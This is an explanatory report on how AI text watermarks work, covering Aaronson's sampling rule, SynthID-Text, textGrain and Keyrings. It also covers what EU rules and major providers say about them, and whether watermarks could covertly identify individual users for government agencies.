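# Covert government use of AI-output watermarks, and how providers' claims about watermarking can be verified

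## How is a watermark hidden in AI output, and who can read it?

An AI watermark is a signal hidden in the text, images or sound that an AI model produces. People do not notice it, but a program called a detector can find it and estimate how likely the material is to have come from that model. The text watermarks now in wide use depend on a key, a secret number that sets the pattern of the signal. Without the key, the pattern looks random.

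Providers, the companies that run AI models and serve their output to users, present watermarks as a way to tell machine writing from human writing. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a variant of Google's method for its Claude models in August 2026, and that OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for ChatGPT text in the European Union that October. A signal that stays in a text after it leaves the provider, and that few parties can read, might also help a government agency find out who produced the text. How the watermark works determines whether an agency could do this in secret and whether anyone could check a provider's assurance that it does not happen.

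### Replacing the random draw

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. For example, after "The ferry left the harbour late because thick fog had", a model might give "settled" a probability of 50%, "rolled" 30% and "drifted" 20%. The sampler would then pick "settled" about half the time. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

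In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, worked out how to replace the random draw that picks each token with one that a key holder could check later. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes his method as a wrapper that changes only the draw and leaves the neural network alone. The sampler feeds the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token into a pseudorandom function, which gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but a key holder can recompute them exactly.

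Aaronson gave the exact rule in a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP. The sampler picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where r is the number the function returns for that candidate and p is the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose the function returns 0.94 for "settled", 0.55 for "rolled" and 0.97 for "drifted". Then "settled" gets 0.94^(1/0.5) = 0.88, "rolled" gets 0.55^(1/0.3) = 0.14 and "drifted" gets 0.97^(1/0.2) = 0.86, so the model writes "settled". "Drifted" isn't chosen despite having the highest r, because a less probable word needs an r very close to 1 to win.

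The rule chooses each word with exactly the probability the model gave it. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest ln(1/r)/p. If r is uniformly random, this value behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, at an average rate of p. When several such alarms run together, each one's chance of ringing first equals its share of the total rate. The rates here add up to 1, so a word with a probability of 50% is chosen half the time. A user without the key would have to break the pseudorandom function to tell this choice from ordinary random sampling.

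### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text also uses a key and a short window of preceding words, but it chooses the next word through a knockout tournament. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) hashed the key with the last four tokens to get a seed. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.

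With three rounds, the sampler starts by drawing eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, repeats allowed. In the ferry sentence, it might draw "settled" four times and "rolled" and "drifted" twice each. Suppose the seed gives "settled" the numbers 1, 0, 1 for the three rounds, "rolled" 0, 1, 1 and "drifted" 1, 1, 0. The sampler pairs the eight candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher first-round number goes through, and a coin toss decides ties. Three copies of "settled" and one "drifted" might survive. In the second round, "drifted" beats one "settled" by 1 to 0, and the other two copies of "settled" form the other pair, so one of them goes through. In the final, "settled" beats "drifted" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word.

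A word that wins such a tournament tends to have more 1s than expected by chance. The detector averages these numbers over all words and rounds, and unmarked text should average about one half. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used thirty rounds in their experiments because more rounds give more evidence per word, although each round adds less than the one before.

With two competitors in each match, every word keeps the probability that the model gave it, averaged over the possible seeds. More competitors per match make the mark stronger but somewhat reduce the quality of the writing. Google chose the version that preserves quality and tested it on roughly 20 million live Gemini responses, some with the mark and some without. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on a smaller model, thirty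 rounds slowed generation by 0.57%. A provider could therefore turn on such a mark without users noticing a change in quality or speed. However, the mark makes answers to the same prompt vary somewhat less from one another.

### Scoring a sentence

A detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model, because the pseudorandom numbers depend only on the key and words in the text. Under Aaronson's scheme, the detector recomputes r for each word and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which is small for most values of r and rises steeply as r approaches 1.

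This example treats each word of the finished sentence "The ferry left the harbour late because thick fog had settled over the water" as one token. Aaronson's prototype used runs of five tokens, so the first four words serve only as context and scoring starts at "harbour". The values of r below are invented.

| Word | r | ln(1/(1 − r)) |
|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.91 | 2.41 |
| late | 0.83 | 1.77 |
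| because | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| thick | 0.97 | 3.51 |
| fog | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| had | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| settled | 0.94 | 2.81 |
| over | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| the | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| water | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Total | | 17.07 |

In unmarked text, r is equally likely to take any of its possible values, so each word scores 1 on average. Ten unmarked words should total about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. About one in forty unmarked ten-word texts would reach a total of 17.07. The detector's operator therefore has to choose a tolerable false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, the threshold for ten words is 18.8, so the detector misses the ferry sentence even though the model marked it.

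Each word gives only weak evidence, but the evidence grows faster than the noise as the text gets longer. A hundred words with the same average would total about 171. The 1% threshold for that length is about 125, and unmarked text would reach 171 less than once in a hundred million tries.

### Why length and choice matter

"Fog" and "the" score low in the table because the model had few plausible alternatives to them. After "because thick", "fog" was so probable that it would have been chosen with almost any r, so its r is an ordinary random number. A word with no alternative scores 1 on average, the same as unmarked text. When two words are equally likely, the one with the larger r is chosen, and the average score rises to 1 + 1/2. With four equally likely words, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08.

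Entropy is the general measure of this freedom. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and zero when only one word is possible. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows with 1/entropy², multiplied by the logarithm of 1 over the tolerated error rate. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length of text needed, while cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles it.

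Better statistics can lower these requirements. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) keeps Aaronson's way of choosing words but replaces the detection score with one that, under simplifying assumptions, is provably close to the best possible for detectors that do not use the model. Because the new detector works on text that the old scheme marked, someone who holds the key can get more evidence from texts already in circulation, with no change to the model. The paper also shows that where there is no entropy, no watermark can work without distorting the model's choices.

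Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives an example where the model has no choice of words: after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", only "Mathematica" will do. It says code generally carries less of the watermark than prose because so much of it has to be exact. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, was more optimistic about code because programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of a sum, and these choices add up over a long program. Neither source gives measurements, and the strength of the watermark presumably varies with the program. When a model proofreads text, it leaves very little watermark to detect, since nearly all the words are the human author's.

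Editing also weakens the mark. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words. Such a drop is unsurprising for this type of mark. In a scheme that scores five-token runs, for example, one changed word spoils its own score and those of the next four, so if the changes fall at random, only about 24% of the runs survive (0.75 to the fifth power). Longer runs make the mark harder to notice but easier to break. Translation or a full paraphrase by another model replaces nearly all the runs, so someone who knows about the mark can usually remove it.

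### Marks that sit outside the words

Some text watermarks are hidden in the characters rather than in the choice of words. Software can insert invisible zero-width characters or replace a Latin letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. These marks survive copying and pasting, but anyone can find them by listing the text's character codes and remove them by converting the text to plain characters. Finding none doesn't rule out a watermark in the choice of words, because that kind uses only ordinary characters.

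Signed metadata, unlike a watermark, leaves the picture or document itself unchanged. Under C2PA, an open industry standard, the software that makes a file attaches a cryptographically signed note about the file's origin. Any compatible tool can read the note, and the signature shows whether anyone has altered it. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format usually removes the note. Metadata can also carry identifying details, but it is a poor place to hide them because the user can read them.

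An image watermark, by contrast, is in the picture itself. The generator either changes many pixels too slightly for the eye to notice or puts a pattern in the random noise from which some models start an image. Such a mark can survive a screenshot, which strips the metadata. An image usually has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does, and no rules of spelling or grammar limit where the signal can go. Users cannot see a watermark in either images or text, but they can at least compare two versions of an image pixel by pixel, whereas a sentence has no unmarked original to compare it with.

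### What a mark can encode

A detector can check only whether a zero-bit watermark is present. A multi-bit watermark encodes a message, such as an account number, that the detector can read. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) uses this distinction to separate watermarks that only trace an output to a model from those that directly identify its user.

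The message can be short. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 33 bits would be enough to give every living person a different one. But a message takes a longer passage of text than a simple yes or no, because the detector needs enough evidence to determine every bit. Small messages are easier, and Aaronson thought that a watermark like Claude's could at least record which model wrote the text, plus a few more bits.

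A zero-bit watermark can still identify an account if the provider assigns each account its own key, an arrangement known as key binding. The provider can test the output against each key, and the key that matches reveals the account.

### Who holds the key

Aaronson considered publishing the key, which would let anyone check a text without asking the provider. But an evader could then keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark, and a forger could write a text that carries the mark and falsely attribute it to the company's model. A scheme with a private key to insert the mark and a public key to read it would avoid the forgery problem, but in 2023 Aaronson did not know how to build one.

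Secrecy solves those problems for the provider but leaves everyone else dependent on the provider. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of police officers who bring a letter to OpenAI and are told that its model did not write it. The officers cannot tell whether the company ran the test at all. A user who wants to know what is hidden in a text likewise cannot check the provider's answer.

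Providers can let others check for a watermark without sharing the key, by running a detector on content people submit. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that Google opened its detection portal to all users in October 2026 for images, video and audio. Access to text detection has been more limited. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson complained that Google had been "stingy" with access to its detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of text detection for eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, news media and independent researchers.

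Having access to a detector gives less power than having the key. A provider that runs the detector can count the queries, log who made them and cut off a customer. An agency with the key could scan as many documents as it liked on its own machines, and the provider would have no record of them.

### Three kinds of covert use

A watermark can involve secrecy in three ways. In the simplest case, the provider does not disclose that its model's output is watermarked, and users believe it is not. The provider may have denied using a watermark or may never have mentioned the subject.

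A provider can also disclose a watermark but conceal what it identifies. Users then think the mark shows only that an AI wrote the text, when it actually encodes an account number or depends on a key that belongs to one customer. Finding a statistical pattern in the text would not be enough to expose the identifying part, because the disclosed watermark already explains such a pattern.

The remaining possibility is that an agency secretly holds the key or has undisclosed access to the detector, even if everything the provider has published about the mark is accurate. What the agency can learn depends on what the mark distinguishes. If all users share one key and the mark is zero-bit, the agency learns that a certain company's model probably helped with a text, but not who used it. Aremu and colleagues describe a more troubling hypothetical, in which a provider gives an authority access to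 the detectors for one investigation, along with the record of which key belongs to which account. If the access and the keys both outlast the investigation, the authority can keep identifying later texts from those accounts. The output is the same whether or not an agency has the key, so no test of the text could reveal the arrangement.

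## What have AI providers said about their watermarks, and what have they left unsaid?

Users cannot read a keyed watermark, so most of what they know about one comes from the company that adds it. For years companies could choose whether to mention a text watermark. EU law now requires them to mark AI output, and several have since named their method, but fewer have said whether the mark can identify a user.

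### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

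Article 50(2) does not prescribe a technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out how providers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it adds no duties to those in the Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with Article 50(2), which it must obey whether or not it signs. By 18 November 2026, the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

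Under the Code, images, audio, video and formatted documents generally need both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must apply one to plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues chose that length because current techniques reach a basic level of reliability there, and they expect the threshold to fall. OpenAI's detector, for example, misses about one in five unedited passages of that length. Rijo reported that it catches about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology. An answer's length is not yet known when the sampler picks the first word, so providers presumably watermark shorter answers too, even when they contain too little text for the detector to work with.

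Signatories must also make a detector available and publish information on how to access it. A signatory therefore cannot comply while keeping its mark's existence secret, but it can keep the key secret, because the Code lets it offer detection as an online service it runs itself.

### No explicit ban on identifying users

The Code sets stricter privacy conditions for logging than for metadata. It encourages signatories to add metadata such as the name of the AI system and the time of creation, but without privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, in which case EU data protection law applies. In logging, a provider stores copies of its output so that it can recognise them later. Providers may log only output, must respect the protection of journalists' sources, and must give users control over what is kept and for how long.

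Sub-measure 1.1.2, the rule on watermarks, has no comparable safeguard. It requires a mark that people cannot perceive and that is hard to separate from the content, but sets no limit on what the mark may encode. No measure in the Code forbids a watermark that contains an account number. The Code requires signatories to protect the private keys that sign metadata, but has no rule on how many watermark keys a provider may use, whether the provider may assign them to customers, or who else may hold them.

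Measure 2.3 comes closest to a ban. If a watermark contains additional information, signatories must include it in the detection results. On a plain reading, a company that encoded account numbers in its watermark would have to show them to people who used its detector, which would make the practice hard to keep secret. But the measure applies only to information in the watermark. Under key binding, the text contains no message, and the link to the customer is only in the provider's records. The detector duties also concern marks that a provider adds to comply with the Code, so they might not cover a second mark added for another purpose.

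The Code's privacy rules for detectors mainly protect the person who submits a text, whose submission the provider must delete after the check. They do not specifically protect the person who generated the text, so a company can sign the Code without promising that its watermark is anonymous. EU data protection law would still apply to a provider that used a watermark to link texts to people.

### Anthropic

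Anthropic has made that promise separately, and more explicitly than any other major provider. In its August 2026 explanation, it wrote that the watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", and that nothing in the watermark "or its key" would let anyone recover information about the user.

A provider could identify customers through key binding, without encoding anything in the text, by keeping a separate list of which customer has which key. Read narrowly, the sentence about the key doesn't rule this out, because the identifying information would be in the list. However, the statement that the mark cannot be traced to a person or organisation would be false if Anthropic kept such a list.

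Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular, which suggests one key for all of Claude's output, but it does not say how many keys it uses. It could change the key over time or use a different one for each model without contradicting anything it has published.

It also says that the C2PA notes it attaches to image files contain no identifying information. Users can check this by reading the notes, but they have no equivalent way to check the claim about text.

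Anthropic's wording on quality is less consistent. Its support page says the watermark does not change the "meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. The August explanation also says the mark does not affect quality, but its opening summary uses the weaker phrase "practical impact". Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) judged the company by the stronger wording and called any loss of clarity or meaning unacceptable. Anthropic's denial that the mark can be traced has no qualifier like "practical".

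Anthropic also says that it applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. On 3 December 2026, it listed 19 models whose text carries the mark in its own products, from the old Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2. An earlier version of the list, published before 10 November, showed no text watermark for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore extended the mark to these models as the December deadline approached. For six older models, it warns that the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

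### OpenAI

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it announced one. Aaronson's work there in 2022 led to a prototype, but the company did not put it into ChatGPT. In 2023 it released a classifier, a program that needs no watermark and instead guesses from the writing itself whether an AI produced a text. It shelved the classifier the same year, as Information Age recalled in August 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* reported in 2024 that the company had developed a way to mark ChatGPT's text but was holding it back, partly because it might harm people with innocent reasons for using ChatGPT, such as non-English speakers. Throughout this period, users had little evidence besides OpenAI's word that the watermark was off.

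The EU deadline changed OpenAI's position within a few months. On 31 July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) said the company was "working to expand" its marking to text. At the time, the company used C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID on images and was extending them to audio. On 12 August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) still described OpenAI's watermarking as focused mainly on images and audio. OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

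The method, textGrain, uses a key only to shift the odds of the next word, whereas under Aaronson's rule the key and the preceding words completely determine it. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, illustrated this to Fan Xiaoli (2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*) with a sentence about the weather that the model is equally likely to continue with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the chance is still 50%, and under any one key the sampler still draws the word at random.

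*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) gives the general rule that the key may determine no more than a fixed share of the entropy at each step. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, and shifting the odds to 70:30 uses about 0.12 bits, or 12% of it. A smaller share leaves the model's answers more varied but gives the detector less evidence per word.

OpenAI has published less about which texts carry the mark. According to Rijo, it planned to introduce the watermark within weeks for "eligible" ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but did not define which output is eligible. EU users therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether a particular answer is marked. Outside the EU, OpenAI said the watermark would not be on by default at launch. Business customers anywhere can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API, which companies use to build their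 own apps. Users of these apps may receive marked text without knowing that the developer chose to mark it.

OpenAI's statement about identity is narrower than Anthropic's. The company says that its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not identify the user or reveal conversations. This describes the detector's output, which can be a yes-or-no answer even if the mark contains more information or the provider tests several keys internally. According to the summary quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI also said that text watermarks do not verify accuracy, settle who owns a text, measure how much a human contributed or prove human authorship. That list does not mention identifying the user. OpenAI had been more direct about images and audio in August, when it said on a help page that a detected signal does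 not identify who created the content.

None of this is evidence that textGrain identifies anyone. OpenAI may simply have described the tool that outsiders will use. It plans to release the technology as open source, which would let researchers check whether the published version can carry a message. They would still need to confirm that ChatGPT runs the same version and find out how OpenAI assigns its keys.

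### Google and Mistral

Google described its text watermark in detail in the 2024 SynthID-Text paper, after deploying it in Gemini. It has said less about what the deployed watermark can identify. The company's July announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), describes SynthID as a tool that helps people understand how content was created. It does not mention keys, user identification or government access.

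Kohli (2026) announced in October, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that Google's public detection site for images, video and audio also checks content made with its industry partners' tools. Massin had named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners. If Google's site can read the watermarks on their output as well as the metadata, a company other than the one that generated an image can detect its watermark. Neither Massin's announcement nor the published summary of Kohli's states who holds the keys in these partnerships.

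Mistral, the French AI company, published its watermarking method on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a watermark, Keyrings, that uses the same family of sampling rules as Aaronson's, and a detector, TextOrca. Mistral reports that TextOrca detects 91–95% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than the 1% in OpenAI's published tests.

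Keyrings uses several secret keys. With a single key, Aaronson's rule picks the same word whenever the preceding words are the same, so repeated requests can produce very similar answers. Mistral says the purpose of switching between keys is to restore variety. Using several keys is therefore not a sign that a provider is tracking customers, but it doesn't rule it out, because the same machinery could support key binding if the provider chose keys by customer. Mistral doesn't say in its summary of the method whether it links keys to users.

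### Providers that have said little

Meta and Microsoft's clearest public commitment on text is their signature on the Code. Meta's researchers have published watermarks for other media, including Stable Signature for images in 2023 and Video Seal for video in 2024. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) cites both. But users can't learn from this research which watermark, if any, is in the text Meta's assistant writes.

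Microsoft hosts other companies' models on Microsoft Foundry, its platform for AI developers. Anthropic states that most current Claude models carry its watermark when customers use them there. Text from a Microsoft service can therefore contain Anthropic's watermark whether or not Microsoft watermarks its own models' output.

xAI, which develops Grok, did not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories in November. Neither did the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Their absence does not show that they add no watermark, because a company can comply with Article 50(2) without signing the Code. Nor does it amount to a denial. None of the four appears to have made a public statement about watermarks in its models' text that would allow users to decide either way.

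DeepSeek and Moonshot also release downloadable models. Someone who runs one on their own computer controls the sampler and can normally leave out any watermark applied during sampling. The companies control the sampler in their own apps, so users there can't be sure that the output has no such watermark.

### Comparing the statements

The table covers text watermarks as of early December 2026. "None known" means the company appears to have made no public statement on the point. Each date is that of the statement or, where there is none, of the comparison.

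| Provider | Mark disclosed | Method named | Identifying content denied | Number of keys stated | Detector access stated | Government access stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (Aug 2026) | Version of SynthID-Text (Aug 2026) | Yes, for the mark and key (Aug 2026) | No, but "our key" (Aug 2026) | Eligible organisations (Dec 2026) | Regulators and law enforcement may use the detector (Dec 2026) |
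| OpenAI | Yes, for some EU text and by choice in the API (Oct 2026) | textGrain (Oct 2026) | Only for the detector's results (Oct 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | Approved researchers and expert organisations (Oct 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| Google | Yes (2024) | SynthID-Text (2024) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | Public site for images, video and audio; text not named (Oct 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
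| Mistral | Yes (Dec 2026) | Keyrings (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | Several, no figure known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| Meta | Commitment to mark only (Nov 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | Commitment under the Code only (Nov 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| Microsoft | Commitment to mark only (Nov 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | Commitment under the Code only (Nov 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
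| xAI | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) | None known (Dec 2026) |

Only Anthropic has clearly denied that its text watermark can identify users. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have each named their watermark but have not said as clearly what it or its keys can reveal. Meta and Microsoft have committed to marking text but, as far as is known, have not explained how. xAI and the Chinese companies have said nothing about marking text.

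The Code requires all signatories to give law enforcement free access to their detectors, so "none known" in the last column does not mean that a company refuses access. No provider in the table appears to have said publicly whether a government agency holds its key.

Providers have been similarly vague about which other companies can use their keys. Anthropic says Claude's text carries the watermark on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The sampler needs the key each time it picks a word, so when a model runs on a partner's servers, software on those servers must be able to use the key. Anthropic may well encrypt the key or prevent the partner from accessing it, but its public explanations do not describe how the key is handled.

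## Can a watermark reveal which user produced a text?

Researchers have built watermarks that identify the account that generated a text, either by encoding an account number in the text or by using a separate key for each account. Both methods work well in tests when the text is long enough and nobody has edited it much. Whether they would work for a service with more than a billion users depends mainly on how much text the investigator has.

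### Encoding an account number

In a simple multi-bit scheme, the key and the preceding word split the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1. Suppose the next bit of the account number is 1, and the split after "had" puts "settled" in the half for 1 and "rolled" and "drifted" in the half for 0. The sampler then raises the odds of "settled". Anyone with the key can recompute the split at each word and read off the bits.

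Single words are unreliable because the model sometimes has no suitable word in the required half, so practical schemes add redundancy. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes a scheme that expands a 24-bit number, enough for 16.8 million accounts, into a 127-bit code and writes one bit per token. Any two codes differ in at least 35 bits, so the closest match is still correct when up to 17 bits are wrong. With 200 tokens, the scheme recovered messages of 16 to 24 bits almost every time. Results were weaker for very short texts from some chat-tuned models, whose word choices are more predictable.

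That scheme changes the model's writing considerably, because it multiplies the odds of every word in the favoured half by about 400 and then always picks the most likely word. A provider that wanted to hide the mark would need a gentler method. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that preserves the model's word probabilities on average. Each token adds a little evidence about several bits of the message at once. In tests on the open model LLaMA-3-8B, the method recovered a complete 32-bit message, which can distinguish 4.3 billion accounts, from 89.8% of 200-token texts. An earlier method that also preserves the probabilities managed 20.8%. With 16-bit messages, the new method recovered the complete message from 76% of 50-token texts.

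These percentages apply only if the investigator already knows that the text carries a mark. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) criticises most earlier tests for assuming this knowledge. Without a further check, a decoder will extract an account number from any text, including one that a person wrote unaided. A provider could add 20 check bits to the message, which would cut the chance of accepting a meaningless number to about one in a million, but these bits take up room in the text. Park and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of their signal to show whether a mark was present, and recovery of 32-bit messages fell to 71.2%.

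Gloaguen and colleagues tested messages of up to 64 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens. They also describe a version of their scheme built on SynthID-Text, so a provider's use of SynthID-Text does not show whether its watermark encodes a message.

An app developer that buys answers from a model provider could in principle mark them to identify its own customers, even if the provider's watermark did not identify anyone. *SAEMark* (2025) describes a method that does not need access to the model's word probabilities. It generates several candidate answers and selects one that matches the identifier assigned to the user.

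Some account numbers may also be easier to recover than others. *QuantileMark* (2026) treats this as a matter of fairness, because evidence can build up faster for one embedded message than for another. A provider using a scheme with this unevenness would identify some customers more reliably than others solely because of their account numbers.

### Giving each account its own key

Under key binding, the provider picks the account whose key gives the highest detector score. Aremu and colleagues tested this with twelve zero-bit methods, nine for text and three for images. They generated the text with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

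The researchers simulated up to 16 "entities", which could represent people or organisations, and gave each its own key. All the entities used the same prompts, so differences in subject matter could not reveal which one produced a text. An attribution counted as correct only if the right key scored highest and also passed a threshold, set so that 1% of outputs made with other keys would pass. With 16 entities and 100 test outputs from each, every method attributed at least 96% of outputs correctly. The nine text methods included SynthID-Text, so the kind of watermark now in Gemini and Claude can identify accounts if the provider gives each account its own key.

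Sixteen accounts is a very small group. The 1% error rate applies to each key separately, so if the errors were independent, a text from someone outside the group would match at least one of the 16 keys about 15% of the time. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about monitoring a whole population.

### Identifying an account without the keys

Aremu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider with no keys and no detector could recognise an account's mark. For text, they used an early watermark called KGW, which favours half the vocabulary at each step. In their set-up, the favoured half depended only on the key and the preceding word. Each key therefore favoured the same words every time after "the", for example, and a program could learn these preferences from enough samples.

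BERT, a small language model, was trained on texts labeled with the entity they came from and then tested on new ones. With the least training data, it picked the right entity out of 16 only 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. With up to 4,000 training texts per entity, it was right 73.0% of the time, and the correct entity was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. For images marked with the Tree-Ring method, accuracy reached 91.0%. However, the Tree-Ring keys also differed in the shape and size of the hidden pattern, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

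Two controls showed that identification depended on the watermark. Accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers removed the watermark and changed nothing else, and also when all 16 entities shared one key. A provider that uses a single key for everyone therefore prevents this kind of identification, although a person's style or choice of subject may still reveal who they are.

In another test, the program had to recognise texts from one target among 16 entities. It found all 100 of the target's texts but also flagged 48 of the 1,500 texts from the others, or 3.2%. At that rate, if the target had written one in every thousand texts that an observer collected, the program would flag about 32 texts from others for each one from the target.

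Few people publish thousands of AI-generated texts under their own name, so an outsider would usually lack the training data. SynthID-Text is also a harder target than KGW because its pattern depends on the last four tokens, and any particular run of four tokens seldom recurs. Aremu and colleagues expect that marks which preserve the model's word probabilities would make identification by outsiders harder, but they tested neither this nor identification from paraphrased text. For the marks that the largest providers use, there is good evidence that someone with the keys could identify which user produced a text, but only weak evidence that someone without them could.

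### From 16 accounts to a billion

In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke argues that a provider could not use per-user keys at scale because testing every key would take too much computation. He also argues that a search across hundreds of millions of users would probably match several of them by chance.

At ordinary detection thresholds, a text would match many of a large provider's user keys by chance. If a provider has 1.2 billion accounts, each with its own key, and the false-positive rate is 1% per key, any text would match about 12 million unrelated accounts.

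Fu and Russell (2025) observed the effect on a smaller scale in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*. As they increased the number of keys from 20 to 2,000, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flagged rose from 17.8% to 29.5%. However, they chose the thresholds to maximise overall accuracy rather than to hold the false-positive rate fixed. A provider that wanted to limit false accusations would raise the threshold as it added accounts.

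In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) held the overall false-positive rate fixed. They generated texts averaging 149 tokens for 1,000 simulated users and extrapolated the results to larger populations. With 100,000 users and a false-positive rate of one in a million, they could identify the source of about half the marked texts, and the strict threshold left the rest unidentified. At that scale, the detector matched every marked text it flagged to the right user.

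The same reasoning extends to 1.2 billion accounts. Detectors often express a score as the number of standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 2.3 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and a threshold of about 7.0 gives a rate of one in a trillion. At that rate per key, checking a text against 1.2 billion keys would produce an average of 0.0012 false matches, or about one for every 830 texts.

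A marked text's score grows with the square root of its length. If a marked text of 200 tokens typically scores 4, one of about 620 tokens (200 × (7.03/4)²) would typically score 7.03. That is roughly 460 English words, the length of a short news article. The table applies the same calculation to smaller groups, keeping the overall chance of a false match at about one in 830.

| Accounts to search | False-positive rate per key | Score needed | Tokens needed |
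|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 13,000 | 3.8 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 830,000 | 4.7 | 280 |
| 1 million | 1 in 830 million | 6.0 | 450 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in a trillion | 7.0 | 620 |

Going from a thousand accounts to 1.2 billion multiplies the number of suspects by more than a million but only slightly more than doubles the text needed. The chance that a wrong account reaches a given score falls extremely fast as that score rises, so a modest increase in the threshold removes a huge number of false matches. The length of an account number also grows slowly. A thousand accounts need 10 bits, and 1.2 billion need 31.

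These lengths are averages, so a marked text whose expected score is exactly 7.0 will miss the threshold about half the time. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts vary by the same amount, catching about 98% of marked texts would require an expected score of about 9, which takes roughly 1,020 tokens.

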